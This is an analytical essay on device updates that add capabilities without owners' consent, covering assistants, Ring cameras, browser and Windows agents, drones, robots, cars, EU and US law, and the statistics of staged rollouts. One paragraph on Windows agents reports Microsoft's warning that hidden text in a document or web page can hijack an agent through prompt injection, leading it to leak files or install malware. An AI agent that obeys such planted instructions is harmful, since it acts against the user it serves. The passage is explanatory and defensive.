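Apple's *iPhone User Guide* describes Apple Intelligence as "integrated across your apps", which is the closest thing to a reason for removing the main switch. In June the writer John Gruber defended the idea by comparing such a switch to one for Spotlight, the search function built into Apple's computers. Tsai replied that users can turn Spotlight off, and that this is a good thing. By October Gruber was more critical, pointing out that a dozen gigabytes is a lot on a Mac with little storage and that some institutions with rules against AI were refusing to install macOS 27. To avoid the AI, those institutions had to forgo the whole update and any new Macs that run only macOS 27.

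Apple was more careful about data than about functions. *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* (Miller, 2026) reports that users have to agree before Apple uses their data to improve its models. *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that Apple added a notice for features that rely on Google's servers. Tsai found no equivalent choice about Apple's own servers, which handle requests too demanding for the device. Apple promises that nobody, including Apple, can read the data there, and that outside experts can check this.

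Availability also varied by region. At launch, Apple withheld Siri AI from iPhones but not Macs in the European Union, and from all its devices in China while it dealt with the regulators.

### Ring's search for lost dogs

Ring, Amazon's doorbell and camera company, launched Search Party in autumn 2025. Until then, an outdoor Ring camera recorded movement and alerted its owner. With Search Party, a neighbour who has lost a dog posts a picture in Ring's app, and Ring's software searches the saved footage of nearby outdoor cameras for a similar dog. When it finds a likely match, Ring notifies the camera's owner, who decides whether to share the clip.

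Ring turned Search Party on by default for eligible cameras, though owners could turn it off for each camera in the app's Control Center. Ring defended this by saying that neighbours see no footage unless the camera's owner agrees. That is a real protection, but owners make that choice only after Ring has used their recordings for a purpose they may never have heard of.

Many people first heard of Search Party in February 2026, when Ring advertised it during the Super Bowl. The advertisement showed cameras across a neighbourhood being used to search for a dog, and critics pointed out that a similar system could search for a person. Ring replied that it had not built Search Party to recognise people. Within days, Ring and Flock Safety, which makes number-plate cameras for police forces, cancelled a planned partnership. That partnership was separate from Search Party, so the cancellation did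 not change what the cameras did.

The cameras can still only watch, record, light up and make noise, but their recordings are now used differently, which affects passers-by as well as owners. Ring never asked passers-by for permission, and they have no setting they can change.

### Agents that click and buy

Browsers and operating systems have gained the broadest new powers, because an agent that can click and type can use almost any service the owner is logged in to. Google and Microsoft were more cautious with these agents than Amazon was with Alexa+.

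In January 2026 Google added a function called auto browse to Chrome. The browser's Gemini assistant could already answer questions about a page or summarise it. With auto browse it can also open sites, compare prices, fill in forms, put goods in a shopping basket and, if the user allows it, sign in with saved passwords. Google offered the function first to paying subscribers in the United States. The user starts each task. Google had treated the Gemini Nano download as routine, but it designed this agent to stop for confirmation before it buys something or posts on social media.

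In November 2025, Microsoft added a setting named "experimental agentic features" to test versions of Windows 11. Windows' assistant, Copilot, could already answer questions and look at the screen. The new setting lets agents work with files and operate programs by clicking, typing and scrolling, in a separate workspace with their own account. The setting is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on.

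Microsoft warned in its explanation that text hidden in a document or on a web page can override an agent's instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent might then leak files or install harmful software. In the same situation, an assistant that only answers questions would give a misleading answer. The warning gives owners a concrete reason to leave the setting off, which most release notes don't provide.

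When an administrator turns on the Windows setting, it applies to everyone who uses that computer, so a parent or employer can accept the risk for the other users.

### DJI's no-fly zones, added and removed

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most consumer drones, long used geofencing, which compared a drone's position with a map and blocked it from taking off or flying in restricted zones, such as those around airports. In January 2025 DJI announced it would replace these zones in the United States with warnings, having made a similar change in much of Europe a year earlier. After the update, a pilot who approached a restricted area saw an alert in the app and could continue.

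The update did not change the drones' motors, cameras or flying abilities. It still counts as a capability expansion, because a drone that would not take off beside a runway before the update would do so afterwards. Flights that legally required permission from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, still required it.

DJI explained that it had introduced geofencing voluntarily, when small drones were new and regulators had few rules for them. Regulators had since written more, including one that requires most drones to broadcast their identity and position, and DJI argued that responsibility belonged with the pilot. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticised the decision and worried about pilots who do not know the restrictions. He has a point, because careful pilots check the map anyway and determined ones could often bypass the block, so geofencing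 did the most good for pilots who did not know the restrictions.

The announcement came at an awkward time, days after a small drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. Because the collision happened before the change, it is not evidence of the change's effects, but it does show that geofencing had not kept every drone away from danger.

Ten years earlier DJI had planned the opposite. After a man crashed a borrowed DJI drone on the White House lawn, the company announced an update that would stop its drones from flying within 25 kilometres of central Washington. The digital-rights group EFF (2015) conceded that there were reasons to restrict that airspace, but objected that DJI could add or remove features without the owners' agreement "or even their knowledge". It suggested that people who bought such a drone did not really own it. EFF also recalled that Sony had pressed PlayStation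 owners to install an update that removed their ability to run other operating systems, and warned that a government or a hacker could use the same update channel.

The 2025 update seems to treat owners better than the 2015 plan, because it returned a decision to the pilot instead of taking one away. But people on the ground or in an aircraft might well prefer the plan, since they bear part of the risk, as strangers did with Tesla's rolling stops. Whether a maker asks the owner is a good test of whether it respects its customers, but the owner's agreement doesn't establish that an update is safe.

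### New actions, new answers and new data

| Change | What was new | Told? | Asked? | Able to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ for Prime members, January 2026 | Actions and answers | Yes, by email | No | Only afterwards, by a spoken command |
| Apple Intelligence back on, September 2026 | Mostly answers and text | Owners discovered it themselves | No | Partly, feature by feature |
| Siri AI, September 2026 | Actions and answers | Yes, publicly | Partly, through a waitlist | Yes, by choosing Siri Classic |
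| Ring Search Party, 2025 | A new use of data | Yes, publicly | No | Yes, by a setting for each camera |
| Chrome auto browse, January 2026 | Actions | Yes | Yes, the user starts each task | Yes, by not using it |
| Windows agents, November 2025 | Actions | Yes, with a warning | Yes, by a setting that starts off | Yes |
| DJI's warnings, January 2025 | A limit removed | Yes, publicly | No | Pilots can stay out of the zones |

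Apart from Alexa+, the updates that added the most powerful actions also gave owners the most control. Chrome and Windows agents can do far more damage than a writing assistant, but they were either switched off by default or did nothing until the user gave an instruction. The makers had selfish reasons for this as well as good ones, since agents cost a lot to run and a company whose agent acts in a customer's bank account without permission can expect legal action.

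The features that makers switched on without asking tended to write, summarise or search. They attract complaints because people encounter them constantly. When a reporter at The Register tried Siri AI in June, the biggest complaint was that an ordinary web search from Spotlight now took several taps. Vargas (2026), in *Every app on my phone has decided I need AI*, complained that software "still can't remember when we've said no". These complaints are fair, and a 30-gigabyte download on a small laptop is more than an annoyance, but they are seldom about an agent that took an action in the world.

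They still matter, because a maker that turns a writing tool back on after the owner has refused it could do the same with an agent. New answers can also lead to new actions. An assistant with permission to read someone's email to summarise it needs only one more permission to send a reply.

Alexa+ is the most worrying case because it can take new actions and Amazon switched owners to it without their asking. Amazon did tell owners, and they could switch back with a short, simple voice command. Still, Alexa+ can book a repair visit, and other companies mostly reserved this kind of rollout for features that write summaries.

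### Robots sold before their skills

Buyers of household robots pay for skills that do not exist yet. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, at $20,000, and promised the first deliveries for 2026. 1X said openly that NEO would start with a few simple tasks, such as opening doors and fetching things, and that updates would add more. If NEO had not learned a chore, the owner could book a 1X employee to control it remotely, looking through its cameras.

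1X's statements about consent mostly concerned those remote sessions. The owner has to approve them and can mark parts of the home as off limits, and 1X's software can blur the people in view. These promises about who may look into a home are sensible, but they do not settle whether the owner will get to approve each new skill before an update adds it.

People who buy such a robot want it to learn, so they have agreed to updates in general, but not to every action that a machine with two arms and two hands might learn. The ability to fold towels and the ability to lift a pan of hot oil would arrive through the same updates, and an owner with small children might want only the first.

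## Do owners notice the change, and have they agreed to it?

If an update enables a towel-folding robot to lift hot oil, an owner who doesn't want it to do so can object only after noticing the change. A new button or an unfamiliar voice is obvious, but it is much harder to notice that a device now assesses situations differently or waits longer before requesting help.

### A model swapped without notice

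Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people can tell that an AI model has changed when nobody tells them. They had 252 people recruited online each do eight searches with photographs from the American Civil War. In each search, a face-recognition model returned a ranked list of similar faces, and the participant looked through it for other pictures of the same person. The researchers switched at random between two Microsoft models, one released in 2017 and the other in 2021. From the second search on, participants had to say whether the model was the same as last time, which gave seven comparisons per person and 1,764 in all. The researchers presented the results in 2025 at CHI, a leading academic conference on how people use computers.

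Participants judged 48.87% of the comparisons correctly, about what guessing would produce. They were right 56.98% of the time when the model had changed but only 38.38% of the time when it had not, which means they reported a change in 61.62% of the comparisons where there was none. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that people are better at spotting a change than at spotting that nothing has changed. A simpler reading is that participants tended to suspect a change whatever the model did, since they reported one slightly more often when it had not changed.

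The older model returned an average of 378 faces per search and the newer one 20, and the page showed participants the numbers for the current and previous searches side by side. Neither this number nor the waiting time, which the researchers deliberately varied, had a significant effect on participants' answers. Participants relied mostly on how accurate the results felt, which must depend partly on the photograph.

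People could not detect the swap, but it changed how they worked. With the newer model, they spent about 17 seconds less on each search and were more inclined to declare a match. They also rated the newer model as more accurate than the older one, at 34 versus 18 on a scale from −100 to 100. Merely believing that the model had changed made almost no difference to their behaviour.

Participants did the task only slightly better with the newer model, finding 62.64% of the true matches in the list, up from 56.05%. About 81% of the matches they declared were correct with either model. Mohanty and colleagues take this as a sign that people don't get the full benefit of an improvement nobody has explained to them. But the researchers may be underestimating the benefit, because they counted only the true matches that appeared in the list, and the newer model listed more of them. In their own benchmark,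 the newer model found 76% of true matches, compared with 54% for the older one.

The photo-matching experiment is an imperfect guide to whether owners would notice changes in a car or a robot. The participants had never used the system before and had little at stake. A driver who takes the same road to work for months has a far better basis for comparison, and Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that longer use could make changes easier to detect. A swerving car is also harder to overlook than a shorter list of faces. On the other hand, the researchers asked about a change after every search, a prompt that drivers don't get. The experiment is probably most relevant to changes in how well a device does a familiar task, and least relevant to new actions, which owners can usually see.

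Telling people that a model is new doesn't help them much by itself. Mohanty and colleagues also asked ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying such photographs, to compare the same two models over two weeks. They knew which model was which and could switch between them, but nobody had told them how the models differed. They preferred the newer one for 54 photographs, the older one for 27, and both together for 19. Their explanations contradicted each other. Some thought the older model was slower, although both took the same time, and one suspected that the newer model was reading the writing on the photographs. Owners are in much the same position when release notes only promise improvements.

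### Chatbots that change under the same name

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), a study of how chatbots judge politics, recorded such a change by chance. The researchers were questioning several chatbots over 30 days when, on 27 September 2026, the French company Mistral moved their account to a new version of its service. On the screen, "incognito" mode became "Temporary chat", and a day later the separate "Think" option disappeared. The chatbot's comments on presidential actions became almost three times as long. Its average score for those actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92.

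Mistral had described the move in its release notes, but a user who had not read them would have seen little more than a renamed option. The new version also has a Think switch, which starts what Mistral calls "deeper, agentic workflows". Someone who remembered the old Think option could easily turn the new one on without realising that it does something else.

People notice when a company takes away a model they like. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found a backlash after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, followed by a recovery. It cites earlier research in which some users felt they had lost a friend. The backlash is good evidence that users care about such changes. But OpenAI had heavily publicized the GPT-5 launch, and people who discuss chatbots on Reddit follow the news about them, so their reaction is weak evidence that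 users would notice an unannounced change.

### Release notes and car owners

Makers often rely on release notes to inform owners. *AutoPreview* (Shen, Wijayaratne and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of existing and potential users of driving automation, in which 59.1% said they rarely or never read release notes. 77.3% wanted to preview how the car would behave before they bought the system or installed a new version. The paper describes this as a simple initial survey, and it may have had only 22 respondents, since 13 and 17 out of 22 would give these percentages.

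They also tested such a preview on ten people. Five watched a video of a simulated car changing lanes under the new software's control. The other five watched a car driven by other software, with arrows on the screen showing when the new software would have changed lanes. When asked afterwards to predict lane changes, the group that saw the arrows was off by 1.0 seconds on average and the other group by 1.5. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that drivers can learn how a new version behaves before it controls their car.

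The market-research company JD Power surveyed 33,268 people who had bought a new car three years earlier, and 40% said they had received a software update in the past year (*Vehicle Software Updates Become More Routine, but Fall Short on Perceived Benefit*, 2026). Of those, 58% noticed no difference and 27% thought the car had improved. Many of these updates must have fixed faults that no driver would see, so the 58% doesn't measure how many people miss a new function. The 40% may also be too low, because it includes only owners who knew about an update, and someone whose car had updated quietly overnight might well have answered no.

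Some Tesla drivers are far more attentive. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and the test version of FSD for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* One driver tried every new release on the same stretches of road. If the car did something really bad on one of them a few times, he or she stopped using the release there until the next one came out. Others stopped using a bad version altogether and waited for the next. One said there was no point in driving the same area again without an update, because the result would be the same.

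These drivers sensibly hold everything constant except the software, which the participants in the photograph experiment could not do. But they are an unusual group. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited them through owners' forums and social media, and 91% were men and 30% were engineers. Even these enthusiasts learned what had changed by trying the software in traffic, which exposed other people to the mistakes.

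*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) reports a smaller set of interviews, with 17 FSD users in 2024. One driver said they had to "restart" their trust after each update. Ten of the 17 named YouTube as a source of information about the system. Mukherjee and colleagues stopped recruiting partly because new releases over several months would have left participants describing different versions of the software.

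### Smart-home owners

Owners of smart speakers, doorbells and thermostats often don't know whether their devices update. In 2019, Haney and Furman, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, interviewed 40 people who used at least two kinds of smart-home device. One said of a voice assistant, "They never ask me. They never prompt me." Haney and Furman (2020) report in *Smart Home Updates* that some owners took the lack of notices to mean that updates were automatic, which was not necessarily true. Others confused an update to the phone app that controls a device with an update to the device itself.

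Most of the 40 participants were well educated and lived in a high-income area, so the average owner may be even more confused. A few had thought carefully about the problem. One worried that an update might add features that weakened privacy or security, and wanted to be able to turn off any such feature.

People struggle to imagine what an update could change on many household devices. Fassl, Neumayr and colleagues (2021), in *Transferring Update Behavior from Smartphones to Smart Consumer Devices*, showed 91 people in Germany update notices for a phone, a phone app, a car, a dishwasher and a pair of self-lacing shoes. On a five-point scale of importance, participants rated the phone's system update 3.69 on average, the car's 3.1 and the dishwasher's 2.29. One participant could not think of any advantage an updated dishwasher might offer, and another judged an update unimportant because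 the notice was green.

Fassl and colleagues suggest calling updates to such devices "maintenance", so that people stop looking for new features and install the updates to keep the device working. This is reasonable for a dishwasher that only needs patches. But if makers used the same word for an update that lets a speaker place orders, owners would have even less reason to check what it contained.

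### When the owner's picture of the device is out of date

People supervise a machine according to what they think it can do. *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system* (2019) describes how drivers form a picture of a system by using it, then judge how risky a situation is from that picture. They over-trust the system when they rely on it for something it can't handle. An update can suddenly make an accurate picture wrong.

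Mohanty and colleagues describe a case from September 2023. After Tesla released a new test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), one driver's car suddenly swerved towards the median of a highway at high speed, and the driver had to intervene to avoid a crash. Other drivers reported similar problems. Someone who had driven many miles on similar roads with the previous version would have had good reason to relax there.

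Rare faults are especially hard to learn about from experience. One driver interviewed by Mukherjee and colleagues said that at a familiar junction the car behaved the same way 98 times out of a hundred, and then did something else "out of the blue". If an update introduced a fault that appeared twice in a hundred passes, a driver who went through the junction once a day would take about seven weeks, on average, to encounter it, and by then another version might have arrived.

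An improvement can create the same problem. Suppose an update made the fault ten times rarer. The driver would go more than a year, on average, before seeing it, and would very likely be watching the junction less closely by the end of that year. The car would still be safer if the driver's attention fell by less than the fault rate, but nobody can tell in advance whether it will.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting an AI system after an update made it perform worse. It also cites a finding that simply telling users that a model has been updated can help repair their trust after failures. This supports giving even a short notice, though it would be better for drivers to hear about the change before a failure.

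Owners can also trust an updated device too little. A driver who gave up on FSD after a bad release, or an owner who found an old version of a voice assistant useless, may never discover that the new one works. This matters more for crash warnings than for conveniences, because an owner who has learned to ignore false alarms may ignore a real one even after an update has fixed the false alarms.

### The argument that owners have already agreed

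A maker that adds a function without asking can reply that the owner agreed long ago. The argument has three steps:

1. When setting up the device, the buyer accepted terms that allow the maker to update it.
2. Someone who accepts a class of changes accepts every change in that class.
3. New functions that arrive by update belong to the class, so the maker does not have to ask again.

People can reasonably agree to an open-ended arrangement without approving each item in advance. Someone who orders a weekly box of vegetables, for example, knows roughly what might arrive and can throw away anything unwanted. Owners often can't predict even roughly what an update will add, and can't remove the parts they don't want.

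Buyers who agree to a class of updates don't know which changes it includes. Someone who installed a Ring camera to watch the front path had no reason to expect that it would later help look for a neighbour's dog. When respondents in Fassl and colleagues' survey could not imagine what a dishwasher update would do, the maker could hardly have learned which changes they wanted from the fact that they accepted one.

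People sometimes hand over decisions they can't foresee, for example when they give a relative power of attorney. The relative then has a legal duty to act in their interest. A maker with general permission to update a device has no comparable duty when it decides what to add, and it may earn money from the new function through subscriptions or orders.

The argument is much stronger for repairs, because the buyer's expectations of the device set a fairly clear limit on them. New actions and reduced supervision both go beyond what the buyer had in mind.

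Even drivers who choose to use a function may not know enough about it to give meaningful consent. Mukherjee and colleagues cite earlier work on what they call a "crisis of informed consent" among people who use partly automated cars without formal training in supervising them or a real understanding of their limits. If drivers' consent is already weak when they buy the car, a later update that changes those limits weakens it further.

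### What it costs to say no

Owners who refuse an update also miss any security fixes in the same package, which weakens a maker's possible defense that owners can refuse updates they dislike. In a later survey of 412 US smart-home users, Haney and Furman (2023) point out that updates may be one of the few tools owners have against security flaws. Respondents overwhelmingly considered updates important and urgent. Installing a combined package therefore shows only that an owner doesn't object to the new function enough to give up the security fixes.

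Leaving automatic updates on is not good evidence of agreement to new functions either. In Fassl and colleagues' survey, 87% had automatic app updates enabled, which is the default on Android phones and iPhones. In a separate field study of 52 phone users, most had never changed the default settings. Those who gave reasons for using automatic updates mostly mentioned convenience and a wish to be up to date. Some people who had turned them off wanted control over the apps that mattered most to them. This suggests that people might let a torch app update itself but still want a say over updates to an assistant that can spend money.

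The problem is older than AI agents. In *Out of the Loop*, Wash, Rader and colleagues compared what 37 Windows 7 users thought was happening on their computers, and what they wanted to happen, with the computers' logs. Software designers had tried to improve security by taking users out of the update process, but Wash and colleagues note that users still have to be involved because they do not want every update.

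### People who never accepted the terms

Techdirt's *The End Of Ownership* describes a man who bought a used Model S with Enhanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving from a dealer. Tesla had sold the car to the dealer in November, checked its configuration remotely three days later, and removed both functions, worth $8,000, with an update in December. At the time, Tesla said only that the car had been "incorrectly configured".

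Although this case involved the removal of functions, and the dispute was partly about whether anyone had paid for them, it still shows a weakness in the argument from prior consent. The second owner had judged the car by what it could do on the day of the sale, and the first owner's agreement with Tesla did not help him predict what it would do a month later. A maker can address this by asking each new owner to accept the terms, but the problem of what those terms cover remains.

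Getting agreement from other members of a household is harder. Eight of the 40 people Haney and Furman interviewed used smart devices that somebody else had installed and managed. Whatever the administrator accepts also applies to them and to guests.

Bystanders have not agreed to these updates. Several drivers told Nordhoff and De Winter that their cars confused or annoyed other people on the road. One described stopping for someone and said the car set off when that person paused to thank the driver. The person had assumed, as people ordinarily do, that a stopped car with an attentive driver would wait, and could not have known that software was making the decision or which version was installed.

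It would be unreasonable to require every pedestrian's consent to every update. Pedestrians don't consent individually to ordinary cars either, but rely on driving tests, traffic law and vehicle standards, through which the public limits the risks that drivers may impose on others. However, those limits may be based on an earlier version of the car. If an update changes how the car behaves around people outside it, the owner can't consent on their behalf, so somebody who represents the public has to be able to examine the change. For cars, this is the job of regulators, who also decide what carmakers must tell drivers.

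### Do people want to be asked?

Many buyers see updates as a reason to buy the product. Kolodge and Rizk (2017), writing for JD Power, reported that Tesla owners in focus groups liked the updates and many felt the steady improvements gave them almost a new vehicle. A maker could fairly say that these owners would find it odd to be asked whether they wanted updates they had already paid for.

This is a good reply on behalf of enthusiasts, but it does not show that owners in general want each change. In JD Power's 2026 survey, which covered many brands, only 27% of the owners who knew about an update thought it had made the car better. People can also want improvements in general and still dislike a particular one.

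Asking for consent too often is a more serious problem. If a maker asked about every bug fix, its customers would soon press "accept" without reading, as people often do with cookie notices. The maker would then have a record of consent from owners who were no better informed. Worse, some owners would put off security fixes along with everything else.

But most updates add no new actions, so a maker that asked owners only about new actions and cuts in supervision would not have to ask often. It would not need to ask separately about functions such as Summon and auto browse, because owners agree to them each time they start them. The argument from prior consent is most needed when a function starts to act by itself, or when an existing function begins to act with less supervision, but it is also weakest in those cases because the owner may never get a chance to say no.

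### What European contract law adds

The European Union's 2019 Digital Content Directive requires more than a general permission to update. Article 19 applies when a business supplies digital content or a digital service to a consumer over a period of time and changes it beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it, and the business must inform the consumer clearly and make the change at no extra charge.

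Stricter rules apply if the change harms the consumer's access to or use of the product in more than a minor way. The business must give reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email, describing the change and when it will happen. The consumer can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of receiving the notice or of the change, whichever is later. The consumer does not have this right if the business lets them keep the unchanged version at no extra cost and that version still meets the terms of the contract.

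Under Article 19, consumers who have accepted a class of changes must therefore still be told about the change itself, but the article does not require their fresh consent. The valid reasons for a change can be broad. The directive's introductory text mentions adapting to new technology or to a larger number of users, and "other important operational reasons".

The right to leave is poorly suited to capability expansions because it applies only when a change harms the consumer's own use of the product. If an update let an assistant book repair visits, the company would argue that the customer had gained something. The customer might have a case if the new version made mistakes or lost an older function, but simply not wanting the assistant to act at all may not count as harm to its use.

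Article 19 also doesn't cover most of the software built into a car, speaker or robot. When software comes with a physical product under the contract of sale, a separate directive on the sale of goods applies, and it has no equivalent of Article 19. That directive makes sellers responsible for supplying the updates, including security updates, that keep the product in line with the contract. If the seller has explained the consequences and the owner still doesn't install an update within a reasonable time, the seller is not liable for faults caused solely by its absence, so refusing an update can cost the owner money.

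An EU customer with a chatbot subscription therefore has clearer rights over an unwanted change than someone who bought a $20,000 robot. Article 19 would probably cover a driving function that the owner subscribes to separately, but not the same function included in the price of the car. The chatbot customer can also leave much more easily, by cancelling and switching to a competitor the same day.

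### The US position on quiet changes

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In a blog post of 13 February 2024, it objected to companies quietly loosening their promises about customers' data, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC says unilateral policy changes for AI product development could be unfair* (2024). As The Trichordist's *@FTC to AI (and other) Companies* (2025) quotes the post, companies that want data for AI may find that the readiest source is "their own userbases". Many of those companies have already promised to protect that data.

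The FTC warned in a blog post that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it adopts looser data practices, such as using customers' data to train AI, and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment to its terms of service or privacy policy". Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC warns quietly changing privacy policies may be an unfair or deceptive* (2024) took this to mean that just updating a privacy policy may not be enough notice, depending on the change. A blog post has less force than a regulation or a court decision, and the phrase "may be" leaves the FTC discretion over which changes to treat as violations.

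The warning fits new uses of data better than new actions. Ring's search for lost dogs used customers' recordings in a new way, but Ring announced it publicly, so the change was hardly surreptitious. The same reasoning could apply to actions if a maker had made a clear promise about them. For example, a company might promise that its home assistant will always ask before spending money, then remove that step in an update and mention the change only in its revised terms. Owners who bought the assistant because of that promise would have a strong complaint, even if they had agreed to updates in general.

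## What risk comes from changing every device at once, and how much does a staged rollout remove?

Even if every owner agreed to an update, the maker would still be changing its whole fleet (all the devices that receive the same software) within days. New products normally spread more slowly. Tesla took about a year to build the 60,000 cars that could use Autopilot in October 2015. If those cars had left the factory able to steer, a serious fault would probably have shown up while only a few thousand were on the road. Because steering came by update, tens of thousands of cars could start steering in the same few weeks.

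Devices with the same software share its faults. When a human driver misreads a road sign, the next driver will probably read it correctly, but a second car running the same program is likely to repeat the first one's mistake. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes three Waymo driverless taxis entering an active construction zone. The next day, another tried to overtake police who were slowing freeway traffic. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars over how they handled closed freeway lanes, and recalled them again the same day because they did not stay stopped when police officers signalled them to.

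Owners decide where to put a device, and who may be near it, based on what it can do when they buy it. An update that enables a towel-folding robot to lift hot oil can make those decisions outdated overnight.

An update can make earlier test results out of date even for the parts of the software it doesn't change, because those parts rely on information from the parts that changed. Waymo discovered this in 2025, when a change to how its cars predict what other road users will do led them to drive past stopped school buses.

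### What a first stage can detect

A staged rollout spreads an update gradually, somewhat as ordinary sales spread a new product. How well it protects people depends on how often the fault occurs, how many devices the maker monitors, and for how long.

Suppose a fault strikes any one device on any one day with probability p. The device gets through that day without the fault with probability 1 − p. If faults are independent of each other, n devices all get through t days with probability (1 − p)^(nt), so the chance of seeing at least one fault is

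1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

The product nt is the number of device-days. If a fleet has 2 million devices and the first stage covers 1% of them, or 20,000, for 7 days, nt is 140,000 device-days.

| Fault rate per device-day | Faults expected in the first stage | Chance of seeing at least one | Faults per day in the full fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 14 | Over 99.99% | 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 | 75% | 20 |
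| 1 in 1 million | 0.14 | 13% | 2 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.014 | 1.4% | 0.2 |

At a fault rate of 1 in 10,000, the first stage produces about two faults a day, and a maker that is paying attention will stop before the whole fleet starts producing 200. At 1 in a million, the week-long first stage will most likely produce no faults. The maker then updates everyone and gets two faults a day, or about 730 a year. Hardly anyone will care if the fault makes a speaker play the wrong song, but two a day is a disaster if it makes a car pull away at a red light.

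For a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-a-million fault, the maker needs about 3 million device-days, or 150 days with 20,000 devices. This estimate uses the rule of three. If a fault has probability p per device-day, 3/p device-days produce three faults on average, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−3), or about 5%.

The rule also works in reverse, so if nothing goes wrong in N trials, the upper 95% limit on the risk is 3/N. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this to surgeons who reported operating on a series of more than 30 patients without complications. A first week of 140,000 device-days without a fault only sets a limit of about 1 fault in 47,000 device-days. At that rate, a fleet of 2 million would have 43 faults a day.

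A larger stage would give an answer sooner, since about 430,000 devices could supply 3 million device-days in a week. Their users would still suffer the same three faults on average. Makers usually widen a rollout in steps instead. If 200,000 devices got the update in the second week, the chance of having seen the one-in-a-million fault would rise from 13% to 79% by the end of that week.

Most of the faults that staging prevents would have happened while the maker was working out what had gone wrong. Suppose that takes three days from the first fault. At a fault rate of 1 in 10,000, the first stage would have about six more faults in that time, and the full fleet would have 600. At 1 in a million, the full fleet would have only six, so staging would prevent far fewer.

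Waiting can also cause harm. If an update gives cars better automatic braking, keeping it from 99% of them for 150 days could easily hurt more people than the rare fault would. Ordinary sales also accumulate device-days faster than they seem to. A new product that sold 2 million units evenly over four years would pass 3 million device-days after about 66 days, with some 90,000 units in use.

### What the formula leaves out

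Real rollouts are usually less informative than this, because some device-days are riskier than others and faults are not always independent. If a particular date or a server failure triggers the fault, the first stage can run perfectly for weeks before every device fails at the same time.

The people in a first stage are often volunteers. Tesla began testing FSD with a small group of customers, and AI labs often start with selected users. The security company CrowdStrike now lets customers choose to be among the first to get certain updates, "essentially serving as guinea pigs", according to The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024). A company that volunteers for this probably has technicians watching for trouble, and the keenest Tesla drivers test each release on roads they know well, so a fault that would injure a less attentive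 user may never injure them. Picking devices at random would give the maker a more representative sample, but owners would lose the choice of whether to go first.

Some hazards are seasonal, so a week of testing in June won't show how cars handle snow, however many take part. Waymo had a similar problem with floods. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars detected water across a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down, and carried on into a stretch it could not cross. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars with driving systems dating back as far as March 2022, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), so the weakness may have existed for four years before a car met the conditions that revealed it. Having the same system in every car also helped Waymo respond on the day of the incident by restricting where and when the entire fleet could drive, which no carmaker could do with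 a faulty brake part.

Harms may go unreported. If the maker hears about only one in ten, the chance that the first stage reveals a one-in-a-million fault drops from 13% to 1.4%. Even a one-in-10,000 fault would have a 25% chance of going unnoticed that week.

People also take weeks to adapt to a new ability. Suppose a car's software makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 device-days, and drivers who are still wary of it fail to catch one mistake in 1,000, which results in one crash per million device-days. If the same drivers relax after two months and miss one mistake in 100, the crash rate is ten times higher although the software hasn't changed. A seven-day stage would end before this increase, because it covers only the week when drivers are most careful.

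### CrowdStrike, July 2024

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. The update only gave Falcon new patterns to look for, so it didn't expand what the program could do, but it shows what can happen when a maker skips a staged rollout. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of them ran critical services. Airlines cancelled 3,000 flights and delayed 11,800, and hospitals cancelled surgeries, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps*. The chairman of the House homeland security committee put the losses at $5.4 billion, according to Healthcare IT News' *CrowdStrike all but assures Capitol Hill*.

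CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a counting error. Falcon compares activity on a computer with patterns that CrowdStrike sends out. One type of pattern had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm for months, because every pattern of that type accepted anything in the 21st field. On 19 July a new pattern required a specific value in that field. Falcon tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

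CrowdStrike's earlier tests and releases provided no information about the fault because none of them used the 21st field. They still gave the company reason to feel safe, since the pattern type had passed a stress test in March and four earlier patterns had worked on customers' computers. A manufacturer can make the same mistake with a new driving function by counting miles on which the function never switched on.

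According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Pattern updates bypassed both the staged release and the customer's choice of version because CrowdStrike classed them as configuration data, not code. Customers who had stayed on an older version still received the bad update if that version was 7.11 or later.

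A first stage of even a few hundred computers would almost certainly have caught this fault. The crash came the next time Windows sent Falcon a particular kind of notification, so p was close to 1. A fast rollback does little for computers that the fault has already disabled. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians at first had to repair the crashed computers by hand, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of them to come back online.

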